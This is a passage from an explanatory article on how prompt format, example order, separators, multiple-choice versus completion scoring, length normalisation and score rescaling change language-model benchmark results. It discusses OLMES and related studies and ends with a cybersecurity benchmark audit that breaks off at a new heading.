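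Lu and colleagues proposed choosing the order of the examples separately for each model. The model first generates artificial test sentences. The evaluator then picks the order under which the model spreads its answers most evenly over the labels, since most bad orders lead it to give nearly every sentence the same label. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, this raised SST-2 accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%. The best orders, picked in hindsight, reached 86.1%. A standard could prescribe this procedure instead of a fixed order, but every evaluation would take more computation, and models would no longer see the same prompt.

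More examples don't reliably solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues still saw high variance with 16 examples. In Lu and colleagues' tests, extra examples raised the GPT-2 models' accuracy but left large differences between orders. *Order Matters* (2025), which compares the effects of example choice and example order, also stresses how hard it is to find an order that works everywhere.

### The character between two examples

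An evaluator must also choose a separator between solved examples, usually one or two line breaks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols as separators. They used the LM Evaluation Harness, where changing the separator takes one line in a task file. They sent each instruction-tuned model the whole prompt in a single user message. The table gives the gap in points between the best and worst separator.

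| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 29.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 16.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 40.0 | 2.6 |

Some of these gaps come from a single unusual separator. Gemma-2-9B scores 65.0 on CommonsenseQA with a question mark between the examples and between 79.0 and 81.4 with every other separator. Llama-3.1-70B's scores on the same benchmark, by contrast, are spread across the range from 35.0 to 74.9. The gaps on ARC-Challenge are much smaller, perhaps because the harness's task file uses the completion formulation, so the model doesn't have to pick a letter.

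Su and colleagues write that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. Their full MMLU results for the three smaller models support a weaker claim. When all three get the same separator, Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma-2-9B with the other 5. Llama-3.1-8B comes first only if an evaluator gives it a good separator and its rivals bad ones, which a shared setup would prevent.

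The low scores are another reason for caution. Llama-3.1-8B reaches at most 52.0 on MMLU here, while the base version of the same model scores 66.9 under OLMES. Su and colleagues wanted a simple pipeline that resembles ordinary use and did not try to get the best score from each model. Something else in the prompt may already have lowered the scores, and a model that does poorly with a prompt may be more sensitive to an odd separator.

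The line break and the exclamation mark worked best overall. The line break is by far the most common of the separators counted in one public instruction-tuning dataset, which would explain its success. To see what a good separator does inside the model, Su and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B find a key in a list and return the matching value. The measured attention to the correct key rose by 25% when line breaks replaced spaces between the entries.

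The first of two remedies Su and colleagues tried was to add a line to the prompt stating which character separates the examples. This raised average accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark they tested. The gain was 1.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B on ARC-Challenge, 14.2 for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU and 27.9 for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA. The gap between the best and worst separator shrank in only five of the nine cases, although they describe the result as greater robustness. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, the gap grew from 29 points to 46, because accuracy rose a great deal with most separators but hardly at all with the underscore.

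The second remedy was to fine-tune a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on conversations with randomly varied separators. This brought no consistent gain over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, but there was little left to gain. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's scores varied across separators by only about 1 point on MMLU and 2 on the other benchmarks. Its MMLU score was at least 57 with every separator, higher than the larger Llama-3.1-8B's score with its best one. Extreme sensitivity to the separator is therefore not a fixed property of these benchmarks, and some ordinary training may remove it.

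### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

Scores for larger and newer models often varied less in these studies, with some large exceptions. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the standard deviation across runs on SST-2 fell from 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 to 0.6 for the 175-billion version, which scored close to the ceiling for that task. On Subj, where the task is to classify sentences as subjective or objective, the larger model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points.

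He et al. conclude that GPT-4 models are more robust to changes in prompt format than GPT-3.5. The score gap between the best and worst format is smaller for GPT-4 Turbo than for GPT-3.5 Turbo in five of their seven comparisons, but larger in the other two. One of those two is translating code from C# to Java, where GPT-4 Turbo's scores range from 68.1 to 83.1. The largest gap in the study, 54 points on HumanEval, is also for a GPT-4 model.

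Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are no less sensitive to separators, but their results are mixed. Llama-3.1-70B has smaller gaps than Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and ARC-Challenge and a larger one on CommonsenseQA. GPT-4o's MMLU scores ranged from 33.0 to 78.6, the widest range of any model they tested on that benchmark. For GPT-4o, they had to extract answers from written text with their own filter, so some of the low scores may reflect answers the filter missed. GPT-4o scored at least 61 with every separator except the question mark and the colon.

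All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how sensitive the strongest models of 2026 are. They do show that a model with a high average score can still be unstable, and that scale can appear to help on one benchmark and hurt on another.

### The OLMES template

No template is best for every model, so a standard has to justify its choice on other grounds. Gu and colleagues aimed for prompts that look natural and make the task clear without long instructions. OLMES normally puts "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" after it, and departs from this where the words would not fit the task:

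| Benchmark | What the model must do | OLMES wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | choose a way to reach a practical goal | "Goal:" replaces "Question:" | the dataset itself presents goals |
| HellaSwag, options listed | choose how a passage continues | no "Question:"; "Choose the best continuation:" before the options | the passage is not a question |
| WinoGrande, options listed | choose the word that fits a gap | "Fill in the blank:" before the sentence | this describes the task |
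| HellaSwag and WinoGrande, options not listed | the same tasks | no added words at all | the model only has to continue a text, as in its training |

For MMLU, OLMES keeps the original opening line that names the subject. It adds no other instructions, which removes one source of variation. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the subject line made little difference to the ranking of models. Two line breaks separate the solved examples.

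Each option letter has a space before it because a leading space can change a letter's token, as it can for "east". Without it, the option's label would begin a line while the letter after "Answer:" would follow a space, so the model would read one token beside the option and have to produce another as its answer. The model may well have learned that the two are related, but its score would depend on that knowledge as well as on its knowledge of science. With a space before every label, both places contain the same token. Gu and colleagues show this for the tokenisers of Llama and OLMo, which otherwise split the text differently.

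These reasons are sensible, but they mostly concern clarity and consistency. Gu and colleagues do not show that "Question:" gives a more accurate picture of a model than "Q:" does. They respond to the worry about fairness by arguing that their format is at least as reasonable as the many others in use, and that developers should build models that cope with any reasonable format. A model that can handle only options labelled with numbers would score badly under OLMES, which they consider acceptable.

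### The five OLMES examples

For HellaSwag, the Open LLM Leaderboard used ten examples and HELM used none. OLMES uses five for every task. Gu and colleagues prefer some examples to none because examples show any model what the task is, including base models that don't follow instructions, and because scores then rise more steadily during training. They stop at five because longer prompts take more compute and earlier studies found little benefit from using more. MMLU already came with five examples, which most teams used.

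The researchers picked the examples by hand from each benchmark's training questions. They read the questions in batches of ten from the start of the file and skipped any that were ambiguous or inappropriate, or that repeated a label or topic too often. If a batch left them with fewer than seven usable questions, they went on to the next. Finally, they reordered the selection so that the first five covered the possible answer labels. This is the layout of the prompt for the ARC-Challenge question about the boat, in the completion formulation. The answers are exact, and a short description in brackets stands in for each question:

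```
Question: [the kind of palm that heats up most when rubbed]
Answer: dry palms

Question: [why fridge doors attract magnets]
Answer: The refrigerator door contains iron.

Question: [the likely cause of a fold in rock layers]
Answer: converging of crustal plates.

Question: [the latest explanation for the end-Mesozoic extinctions]
Answer: impact of an asteroid created dust that blocked the sunlight

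Question: [something that a dog's parents do not pass on]
Answer: the size of its appetite

Question: [the direction in which the wind pushes the boat]
Answer:
```

Three of the example questions, in their original wording, refer to a list of options that this version of the prompt doesn't show. Some answers end in a full stop and others don't, because OLMES takes the text from the dataset unchanged. In the multiple-choice version, each example ends in a letter.

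Balanced labels are a response to the bias that Zhao and colleagues found. If four of the five example answers were A, a weak model might answer A to everything. The balance can only be approximate, since five examples cannot divide evenly between the two options of PIQA or the four of most ARC questions. Balancing also doesn't remove a model's preference for the most recent label, because some label has to come last. The completion formulation has no letters to balance, so the rule matters there mainly for BoolQ, where every answer is "yes" or "no".

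Choosing the examples by hand avoids the mistakes and unbalanced sets that a random draw might include. Gu and colleagues expect random examples to move scores more than the small changes they tested within the rules, but they report no direct comparison. The five examples can be arranged in 120 orders, of which only one is used. Fixing the order ensures that two teams testing the same model use the same prompt, but another order might suit some models better and others worse.

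## Multiple choice or completion, and how answer probabilities are normalised

Whether the prompt lists the answer options can matter more than its wording or its examples. Gu and colleagues illustrate the two formulations with a question from ARC-Easy about the main material in Earth's core. In the multiple-choice formulation (MCF), the prompt has this layout, with a description in brackets in place of the question:

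```
Question: [what Earth's core mostly consists of]
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

The harness scores the four letters. In the completion formulation (CF), it scores the words "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz", and the prompt does not list them:

```
Question: [what Earth's core mostly consists of]
Answer:
```

People take such tests in multiple-choice form, but the completion form (CF) is closer to a base model's training. OpenAI introduced CF with GPT-3 in 2020 because the model gave much better answers that way. CF is weaker when a question depends on its alternatives, because the model never sees them. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense on its own, and the question about Earth's core contains the phrase "which of the following materials" with no list after it.

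### Weak models need CF and strong models need MCF

Gu and colleagues ran 15 base models both ways. The table gives the accuracy of seven of them. Random guessing would score about 25% on each of the three benchmarks.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, MCF | ARC-Challenge, CF | MMLU, MCF | MMLU, CF | HellaSwag, MCF | HellaSwag, CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1 | 31.4 | 26.5 | 31.1 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
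| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 28.0 | 42.1 | 27.7 | 79.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.2 | 46.4 | 28.3 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 78.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 46.2 | 44.4 | 41.4 | 78.9 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 54.4 | 42.4 | 50.0 | 80.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.6 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 50.3 | 71.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama3-70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 60.7 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

On ARC-Challenge, Falcon-7B scores barely above chance in MCF, about the same as Pythia-1B, a model a seventh of its size. In CF the two are 18 points apart. But CF greatly understates the ability of Llama3-70B, which gets 31.0% of the questions wrong in CF and only 6.3% in MCF.

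The choice of formulation can greatly change the measured gap between two models. On MMLU, the April 2024 version of OLMo beats the original by 26 points in MCF but by only 2 points in CF. The original's CF score of 40.5 is well above chance, so it had some of the knowledge MMLU tests but could not use it to answer with the right letter. Part of the 26-point gain must come from learning the format.

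Gu and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B-0424 throughout its training on MMLU's validation questions. For roughly the first 400 billion tokens of training text, its MCF score stayed at chance while its CF score gave a useful signal. Then the MCF score climbed past the CF score, which levelled off. A developer looking only at MCF would have seen no progress for a long time, then a sudden jump.

GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier EleutherAI model, scores 72.4 on ARC-Easy in CF and 26.5 in MCF. Biderman and colleagues write that if MCF had been the usual method at the time, researchers might have decided that the model's training data was bad and wasted a great deal of work on the wrong problem.

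Whether a model can answer questions in the multiple-choice formulation (MCF) depends on more than its size. Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B, a 2024 model with half a billion parameters, scores 45.3 on MMLU in MCF, 17 points more than the much larger Falcon-7B.

### Matching an answer to its letter

In MCF, a model has to predict the right answer phrase and then map it to the symbol beside it, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes. CF does not require the second step, which an earlier paper, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), named symbol binding. A model with this skill should choose the same answer whatever order the options come in, as people generally do. In the 2022 paper's tests on OpenBookQA, models trained on code or on following instructions did this well. Training on code may help because programs often use labels to refer to things, for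 example in lists and dictionaries.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) examined the internal steps by which language models answer multiple-choice questions. Its results suggest that a model selects an option before the prompt asks for the answer, and attaches the letter only shortly before it responds. A wrong letter can therefore mean that the model selected the wrong option, or that it selected the right one but attached the wrong letter.

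### Some tasks suit one formulation better

On HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues, even Llama3-70B does no better in MCF than in CF. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 22 newer models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Without any solved examples, the models averaged 77.8 on ARC-Challenge in MCF and 41.5 in CF. On HellaSwag they averaged 34.4 in MCF and 70.8 in CF. Scores were also higher in CF on PIQA and WinoGrande, by 18 and 7.5 points, but higher in MCF on MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, by 23 to 30 points.

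Lee and colleagues attribute this to the tasks themselves. Choosing the next sentence of a story is almost exactly what a model does in training, and listing lettered options makes the task less familiar. A question that begins "Which of the following", however, can't be answered without its options. The pattern held for nearly all their models, so they conclude that the preference depends on the task rather than the model.

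The OLMES results, obtained with five solved examples, partly contradict that conclusion. Among the 40 models Gu and colleagues published scores for, Qwen2-7B, Gemma2-9B, Zamba2-7B and Qwen2.5-72B all score higher on HellaSwag with MCF than with CF. Qwen2.5-72B does so on all ten tasks and reaches 97.5 on HellaSwag. CF's advantage on continuation tasks can probably disappear when a model is capable enough and is given a few examples. Lee and colleagues also found that examples narrowed the gap, although ten were often not enough to close it.

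Lee and colleagues' CF scores also look suspiciously low. On CommonsenseQA, their 22 models average 39.7 in CF, while even Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, scores 50.9 under OLMES. The CF prompt they show for MMLU contains only the question, without "Answer:" after it, and they correct for answer length differently from OLMES. Some of the gap they attribute to the task may therefore come from an unhelpful version of CF.

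### Four ways to compare answers of unequal length

In MCF every candidate is a single letter, so the harness can compare the probabilities directly. In CF the answers differ in length, and every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. Short answers therefore have an advantage that has nothing to do with the question. Gu and colleagues compare four scoring rules, of which three correct for this or for a related bias. If q is the prompt and a is an answer, the harness picks the answer with the highest value of one of these:

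- **None:** ln P(a | q)
- **Per token:** ln P(a | q) / number of tokens in a
- **Per character:** ln P(a | q) / number of characters in a
- **PMI:** ln P(a | q) − ln P(a | u)

The natural logarithm, ln, is negative for any probability below one, so the best score is often the one closest to zero. In the last rule, u is the prompt "Answer:" with no question before it. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more probable the answer becomes when the prompt includes the question.

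The rules can disagree completely. In this invented example, bold type marks the answer that each rule picks:

| Answer | ln P with the question (none) | Tokens | Characters | ln P without the question | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **−3.0** | 1 | 4 | −6.0 | −3.00 | −0.75 | 3.0 |
| B | −4.4 | 4 | 10 | −7.0 | **−1.10** | −0.44 | 2.6 |
| C | −5.4 | 3 | 18 | −8.0 | −1.80 | **−0.30** | 2.6 |
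| D | −6.0 | 3 | 12 | −14.0 | −2.00 | −0.50 | **8.0** |

Without a correction, A wins because it is short. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens favours B, which has the most tokens, and dividing by the number of characters favours C, which has 18. D is the least probable of the four, but it wins when each answer's probability is compared with its probability without the question. The model would hardly ever produce such an unusual phrase unprompted, and the question makes it about 3,000 times as probable (e⁸), compared with 20 times for A (e³). The model's probabilities are the same under all four rules, but it gets the question right under only one.

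### Which rule OLMES fixes for each task

Gu and colleagues tried the rules on all 15 models and chose one for each task. The table gives the average CF accuracy under each rule. The last column shows how many points, on average, the OLMES rule falls below the best rule for each model.

| Task | None | Per token | Per character | PMI | OLMES rule | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 | PMI | 0.2 |
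| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 | PMI | 0.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 | PMI | 0.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 | per character | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 | per character | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 39.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.2 | per character | 0.4 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 | per character | 0.2 |
| Social IQa | 51.5 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 53.0 | per character | 0.1 |
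| BoolQ | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 70.5 | none | 1.1 |
| WinoGrande | – | – | – | – | none | 0.0 |

The three tasks that use PMI tend to have answers in unexpected words, such as "Whirlpool bath" where most people would write "Bathtub". A model may identify a bath as the right answer but give most of its probability to the more common word. PMI corrects for this by comparing each phrase's probability given the question with its probability without the question. On OpenBookQA, PMI was the best rule for all 15 models and raised average accuracy by 21 points over no correction.

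On PIQA, where the model chooses a way to reach a practical goal, the same PMI correction gives a score 13 points lower than the per-character rule does. A sensible method often sounds more plausible than a silly one even when the goal isn't shown, and PMI probably removes that useful information. PMI also needs an extra pass through the model for each answer, so Gu and colleagues avoid it unless they have a strong argument or clear results in its favour. On MMLU it was the best rule for slightly more than half of the models, but they still chose the per-character rule, which takes less compute.

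The small shortfalls are some evidence that one rule per task is enough, although Gu and colleagues chose the rules using the same 15 models. A few models have larger shortfalls. For example, Llama3-8B scores 69.9 on CommonsenseQA with PMI and 74.2 with the per-character rule. This barely affects its published score, because OLMES reports its MCF score of 73.9 instead.

WinoGrande scores need no normalisation because the harness puts each of the two candidate words in the gap and compares the probabilities of the rest of the sentence, which is the same both times.

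BoolQ is the only task where Gu and colleagues reject a scoring rule on principle even though it gives a slightly higher average. The only answers are "yes" and "no", each a single token, so there is no length bias to remove. Per-character normalisation still treats them differently because "yes" has one more letter, making it 4 characters long and "no" 3 when OLMES counts the leading space. If the two probabilities sum to 1, "no" wins only when its probability is above about 55%. This accidental bias towards "yes" raises OLMo-1B's score from 51.3 to 56.0 and Pythia-1B's from 56.6 to 61.1 without improving either model's understanding of the passages.

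Ai2 later dropped BoolQ from the suite it uses to develop base models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a newer model family, models usually switch between the more common answer and the less common one, which makes the score too noisy to guide decisions.

### The dispute over tokens and characters

The LM Evaluation Harness reports scores both uncorrected and corrected for length in bytes, which in plain English text is the same as length in characters. It does not report per-token scores because, according to EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a score should not depend on how a model's tokeniser splits text. Two models that assign the same probability to every string could still get different per-token scores.

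In the invented example above, if a second model gave each answer the same probability as the first model did, but its tokeniser split B into two tokens instead of four, B's per-token score would fall from −1.1 to −2.2. The per-token rule would then pick C.

Gu and colleagues consider this objection irrelevant because the correction only ranks the candidate answers to one question for one model, all of which are split by the same tokeniser. They think it is a worse flaw for a rule to favour "yes" over "no" because of how the words are spelled.

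EleutherAI's argument is stronger for comparing models from different developers, since two models that assign identical probabilities should get identical scores. The choice of rule makes little difference in practice. Averaged over the 15 models, scores under the two rules never differ by more than 2.3 points, and the per-character rule gives higher scores on every task in the table with longer answers except OpenBookQA.

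The objection does not apply when all the models share a tokeniser. *FineWeb2* (2025), which compares training datasets in many languages, normalises per token for this reason and uses PMI for its harder tasks. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, normalises by bytes when it scores base models and has instruction-tuned models write out their answers instead.

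### Reporting the better of the two formulations

OLMES keeps the higher of a model's two scores on each task, so an average can mix scores from both formulations. Llama3-8B's average of 78.7 combines six MCF scores with four CF scores. Either formulation alone would have given it at most 74.7.

The rule also changes how models compare. Over the ten tasks, Llama2-7B scores 0.8 points higher than OLMo-7B-0424 in CF, 13.2 points lower in MCF, and 6.5 points lower under the OLMES rule.

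Taking the higher of two scores biases the result upward. Suppose a model's true accuracy is the same in both formulations. Each measured score contains some chance error, and the rule always keeps the score with the more favourable error. If the two scores are independent and have the same standard error, the reported score will exceed the true accuracy by about 0.56 standard errors on average. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a typical standard error is 2.2 points and the expected excess would be about 1.2 points.

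The real bias is smaller because both formulations use the same questions, and a lucky set of questions tends to raise both scores. If r is the correlation between the two errors, then

expected excess = standard error × √((1 − r) / π)

A correlation of 0.5, for example, would reduce the excess on OpenBookQA to 0.9 points.

The excess also shrinks quickly when one formulation is clearly better, because chance then rarely decides which score the rule keeps. The difference is usually clear. In Gu and colleagues' published results for 15 models on ten tasks, the MCF and CF scores are within 2 points of each other in only 8 of the 150 cases. Three of the eight belong to Llama2-7B, which seems to have been just learning to use letters. An evaluator could remove the bias altogether by choosing the formulation on a separate set of questions.

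A more serious difficulty is that the rule can compare scores from two different tests. Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B on ARC-Challenge by 10 points when both use CF. Under OLMES it leads by 29, because Mistral-7B's score comes from MCF and Falcon-7B's from CF. The MCF prompt lists the answer options, which Mistral-7B could compare with each other but Falcon-7B could not make use of. Gu and colleagues consider the MCF score more representative of what a strong model can do, and a developer choosing a base model would probably agree. But the 29-point gap does not measure the difference in the two models' knowledge of science.

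The rule also partly protects against another weakness of MCF, which is that weak models often favour one letter whatever the question. Since the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters, such a model scores close to chance in MCF, and OLMES uses its CF score instead, which does not depend on the order of the options. Gu and colleagues considered running every question with the options rotated through all positions, but decided that the small gain was not worth the extra computation.

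Lee and colleagues object that picking the better formulation for each benchmark records the difference without explaining it. They instead trained a small language model to pick the formulation for each question, using signals from the behaviour of larger models. They report substantial gains in accuracy when prompts contained no solved examples. Hand-written rules based on the question's grammar brought no consistent gain.

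Choosing the formulation separately for each question increases the risk of upward bias. If an evaluator gave credit whenever either formulation produced the right answer, a model that guessed at random among four options would score 44% instead of 25%. Lee and colleagues do not score answers this way, but their classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer. An evaluator would therefore need the answer key to decide how to ask each question, which is hard to defend in a test meant to compare models.

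### Putting chance at zero

Evaluators also use "normalisation" for something quite different, which is rescaling a finished score so that guessing counts as zero. A score of 50 means nothing on a test with two options and a good deal on a test with ten. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, from June 2024, therefore converts each score before averaging:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

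With two options, random guessing scores 50 on average, so a raw score of 75 becomes 50 after normalisation. On benchmarks with written answers, guessing scores almost zero, so the raw scores stay the same.

Hugging Face illustrates the effect with two imaginary models and two hard benchmarks, one with written answers and one with two options per question. Model A scores 0 and 52, and model B scores 10 and 40. On raw averages, A leads by 26 to 25. After rescaling, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes −20. If the leaderboard counts scores below chance as zero, B leads by 5 to 2, which is the reversal Hugging Face describes, though its arithmetic is slightly off. If negative scores are kept, A still leads, by 2 to −5, so the reversal depends on counting scores below chance as zero, which treats them as bad luck.

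Rescaling also changes how much each benchmark counts. It doubles every difference on a two-option test and multiplies differences on a four-option test by 4/3. On GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, Hugging Face reports a rescaled score of 19.67 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and 4.92 for the instruction-tuned version. The gap of almost 15 points corresponds to 11 points of accuracy. Chance errors grow by the same factor, so rescaling doesn't make the gap more statistically significant.

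The correction is accurate only if the chance level is right. For MMLU-Pro, the leaderboard assumed ten options per question. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, a user named ekurtic pointed out that 17% of the questions have between three and nine. The true chance level must be between 10.2% and 14.0%, so a model that guessed would have scored at most 4 points above zero. The leaderboard's maintainers agreed and invited a correction, but later closed the discussion because nobody had continued it. For benchmarks with several parts, they rescaled each part separately. In *Raw results to normalized results*, Ilyasch2 asked about MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, and a maintainer explained that its murder mysteries have two options and therefore a chance level of 50%. Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard, which evaluated more than 11,000 models, as archived.

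### What an average gives weight to

In the discussion of MMLU-Pro, ekurtic proposed grouping the questions by number of options, rescaling each group's score and averaging the results. A plain average would give the ten-option questions, which make up 83% of the test, the same weight as the handful with three options. Another user asked about weighting, and ekurtic preferred to count all questions equally.

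This is again the choice between a macro and a micro average. Suppose a model gets 80% right in a subject with 100 questions and 50% in a subject with 1,500. The micro average, which weights every question equally, is 51.9%, while the macro average, which weights every subject equally, is 65%. The gap between the two averages is much smaller on MMLU because a model's scores vary over 57 subjects and the differences partly cancel out.

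The overall OLMES score weights its ten tasks equally, so a question in OpenBookQA counts 28 times as much as one in MMLU. Three of the ten tasks test science, and adding a fourth would make the average favour models that are good at science even more.

For Olmo 3, Ai2 tried to find a better basis for weighting benchmarks. Its researchers collected 23,000 scores from 70 models and grouped benchmarks that rank models in a similar order. They then moved some benchmarks by hand so that every group contained tasks of one format, and averaged the scores within each group. The six groups include science and technology questions, other multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. After analysing the noise in each benchmark, Ai2 also dropped the 1,000-question samples of the original OLMES and used full test sets where it could.

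### When the choices add up

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares two setups that differ in most of these respects. It applies them to six Norwegian models with 2 billion parameters that differ only in their training text. One setup used CF with no length correction, rescaled scores so that chance was zero, and averaged by category of task. The other used MCF, measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, expressed each score as a distance from that benchmark's average, and gave every task the same weight. The two setups ranked 12 of the 15 possible pairs of models in opposite orders. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web collection, came first in the first setup and last in the second.

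The example is extreme, because the second setup uses MCF on models that are too small for it. Qian and colleagues' own results favour CF for models of this size. They tested many combinations of settings on 26 such models in four languages, and judged each setup by whether scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance, and ranked the models in the same order from one checkpoint to the next. They compared pairs of setups that differed in a single choice. CF won 76% of its comparisons and MCF 20%. For three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%.

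They criticise OLMES for choosing its settings by convention and by the accuracy they yield, without any such test of quality. This criticism is fair for most of the normalisation rules, but not for BoolQ, where Gu and colleagues rejected the rule with the higher average. The new criteria mostly support OLMES's choices. Character normalisation won 55% of the time, slightly more often than the alternatives, and five solved examples worked better than none. On the small models, PMI separated scores from chance better than the other rules, but its scores rose least steadily during training.

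Accuracy did worst. For the 2-billion-parameter models, it won 6% of its comparisons, while the plain probability of the correct answer won 93%. Accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes all the others, so a small model can improve for a long time without any effect on its score. For the larger models, accuracy won 37% of its comparisons. The choice of rescaling method made little difference with answer probabilities, whose chance level is zero. With accuracy, subtracting chance or leaving the scores alone clearly beat the methods that adjust each benchmark to the spread of its scores.

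## Scoring answers that the model writes out

Some tests ask for a number, a phrase or a program, and many commercial models keep their probabilities hidden. In either case the model has to write out its answer, which adds several settings to the setup:

| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Chat template | the markers that show an instruction-tuned model where each speaker's turn begins and ends |
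| System prompt | standing instructions placed before the user's first message |
| Temperature | how random the choice of each token is |
| Token limit | how much the model may write |
| Stop sequence | a piece of text that makes the harness end the answer |
| Extraction rule | which part of the text counts as the final answer |
| Rule for unreadable answers | whether a text with no recognisable answer counts as wrong or drops out of the average |

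### OLMES-Gen

Ai2 extended OLMES to written answers when it developed its OLMo 2 models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes the resulting suite, OLMES-Gen, which has five tasks. Natural Questions and Jeopardy test factual knowledge, while SQuAD, DROP and CoQA contain questions about a passage. CoQA is the only task without the usual five hand-picked examples, because each of its questions continues a conversation and the earlier answers show the model what form to use.

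The official lists of accepted answers are often incomplete, so OLMES-Gen gives partial credit with a measure called F1. Precision, P, is the share of the model's words that also occur in the official answer. Recall, R, is the share of the official answer's words that the model used. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the official answer is "twelve days". The reply "It lasted twelve days in total" has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.5. The correct answer "12 days" and the wrong answer "ten days" also score 0.5.

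Extra words lower an answer's F1 score even when the answer is correct, which may explain some odd DROP scores for instruction-tuned models. Qwen 2.5 scores 54.4 with 7 billion parameters but only 34.2 with 72 billion. GPT-4o mini scores 36.3, about half the score of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The stronger models are unlikely to be worse at reading comprehension, so they probably word their answers differently.

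For instruction-tuned models, Ai2 uses a chat template to format the prompt as a conversation on every task except DROP. On four tasks, including GSM8K, each solved example appears as a separate exchange, as if the model had already answered it.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, were also difficult to score. Ai2 deleted the thinking of one such model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and graded the text that followed. On two tasks the model had put its answer inside the thinking, so Ai2 reported no score for them. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have produced a very low score.

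### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) measured how much such settings matter by running ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. Most questions are multiple-choice, but some ask for a severity rating or the name of a hacker group. The models include OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemma-4, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and four that their developers had specialised for cybersecurity.

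The researchers describe a benchmark score as the result of five stages:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. P turns the questions in dataset D into prompts, and model m answers them in the inference step, I. E then extracts and marks the answers, and A aggregates the marks into a score.

Berriche and colleagues divided the last four stages into nine settings, or 72 across the eight benchmarks. The documentation left 36 of these undefined and did not match the released code or examples on another 8. The stop sequence was not documented for any of the benchmarks.

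The audit found 15 kinds of failure. When a choice affected only the scoring, the researchers re-scored saved answers so that nothing else could change. For choices about prompts and decoding, they had to generate new answers.

| Stage | Failure | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | a benchmark tests almost only recall or almost only analysis | over 95% of questions of one kind |
| Dataset | the official answer is wrong | 238 errors among 998 suspect answers checked |
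| Prompt | a placeholder in the instructions confuses the model | 90.9 points |
| Prompt | the question seems to want one answer when several are right | one letter given on 33.0% of such questions |
| Prompt | the model explains itself, and the harness reads a stray letter | 48 points |
| Inference | the stop sequence cuts off the answer | 85.9 points |
| Inference | the token limit is too low for the service | 81 points |
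| Inference | the paper and the code use different decoding | 40 points |
| Extraction | two rules find different answers in one text | 79.7 points |
| Extraction | unreadable answers drop out of the average | 99.8 points |
| Extraction | a high number is good on one benchmark and bad on another | 5 ranks |
| Extraction | worked examples or requests for reasoning change what the harness can read | 40 points |
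| Aggregation | one score uses probabilities and another uses written answers | 40.9 points |
| Aggregation | similar tasks give different partial credit | 70 points |
| Aggregation | percentages with different denominators appear side by side | 90.5 points |

These are worst cases. Five of the 15 failures appeared in only one benchmark, and the typical effect can be small. For example, the choice of extraction rule changed the median affected model's score by 1.3 points. The 90.9 and 48 points in the prompt rows are rough estimates, because they come from comparing the affected model with other models instead of with itself under a better prompt.

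### How an answer goes missing

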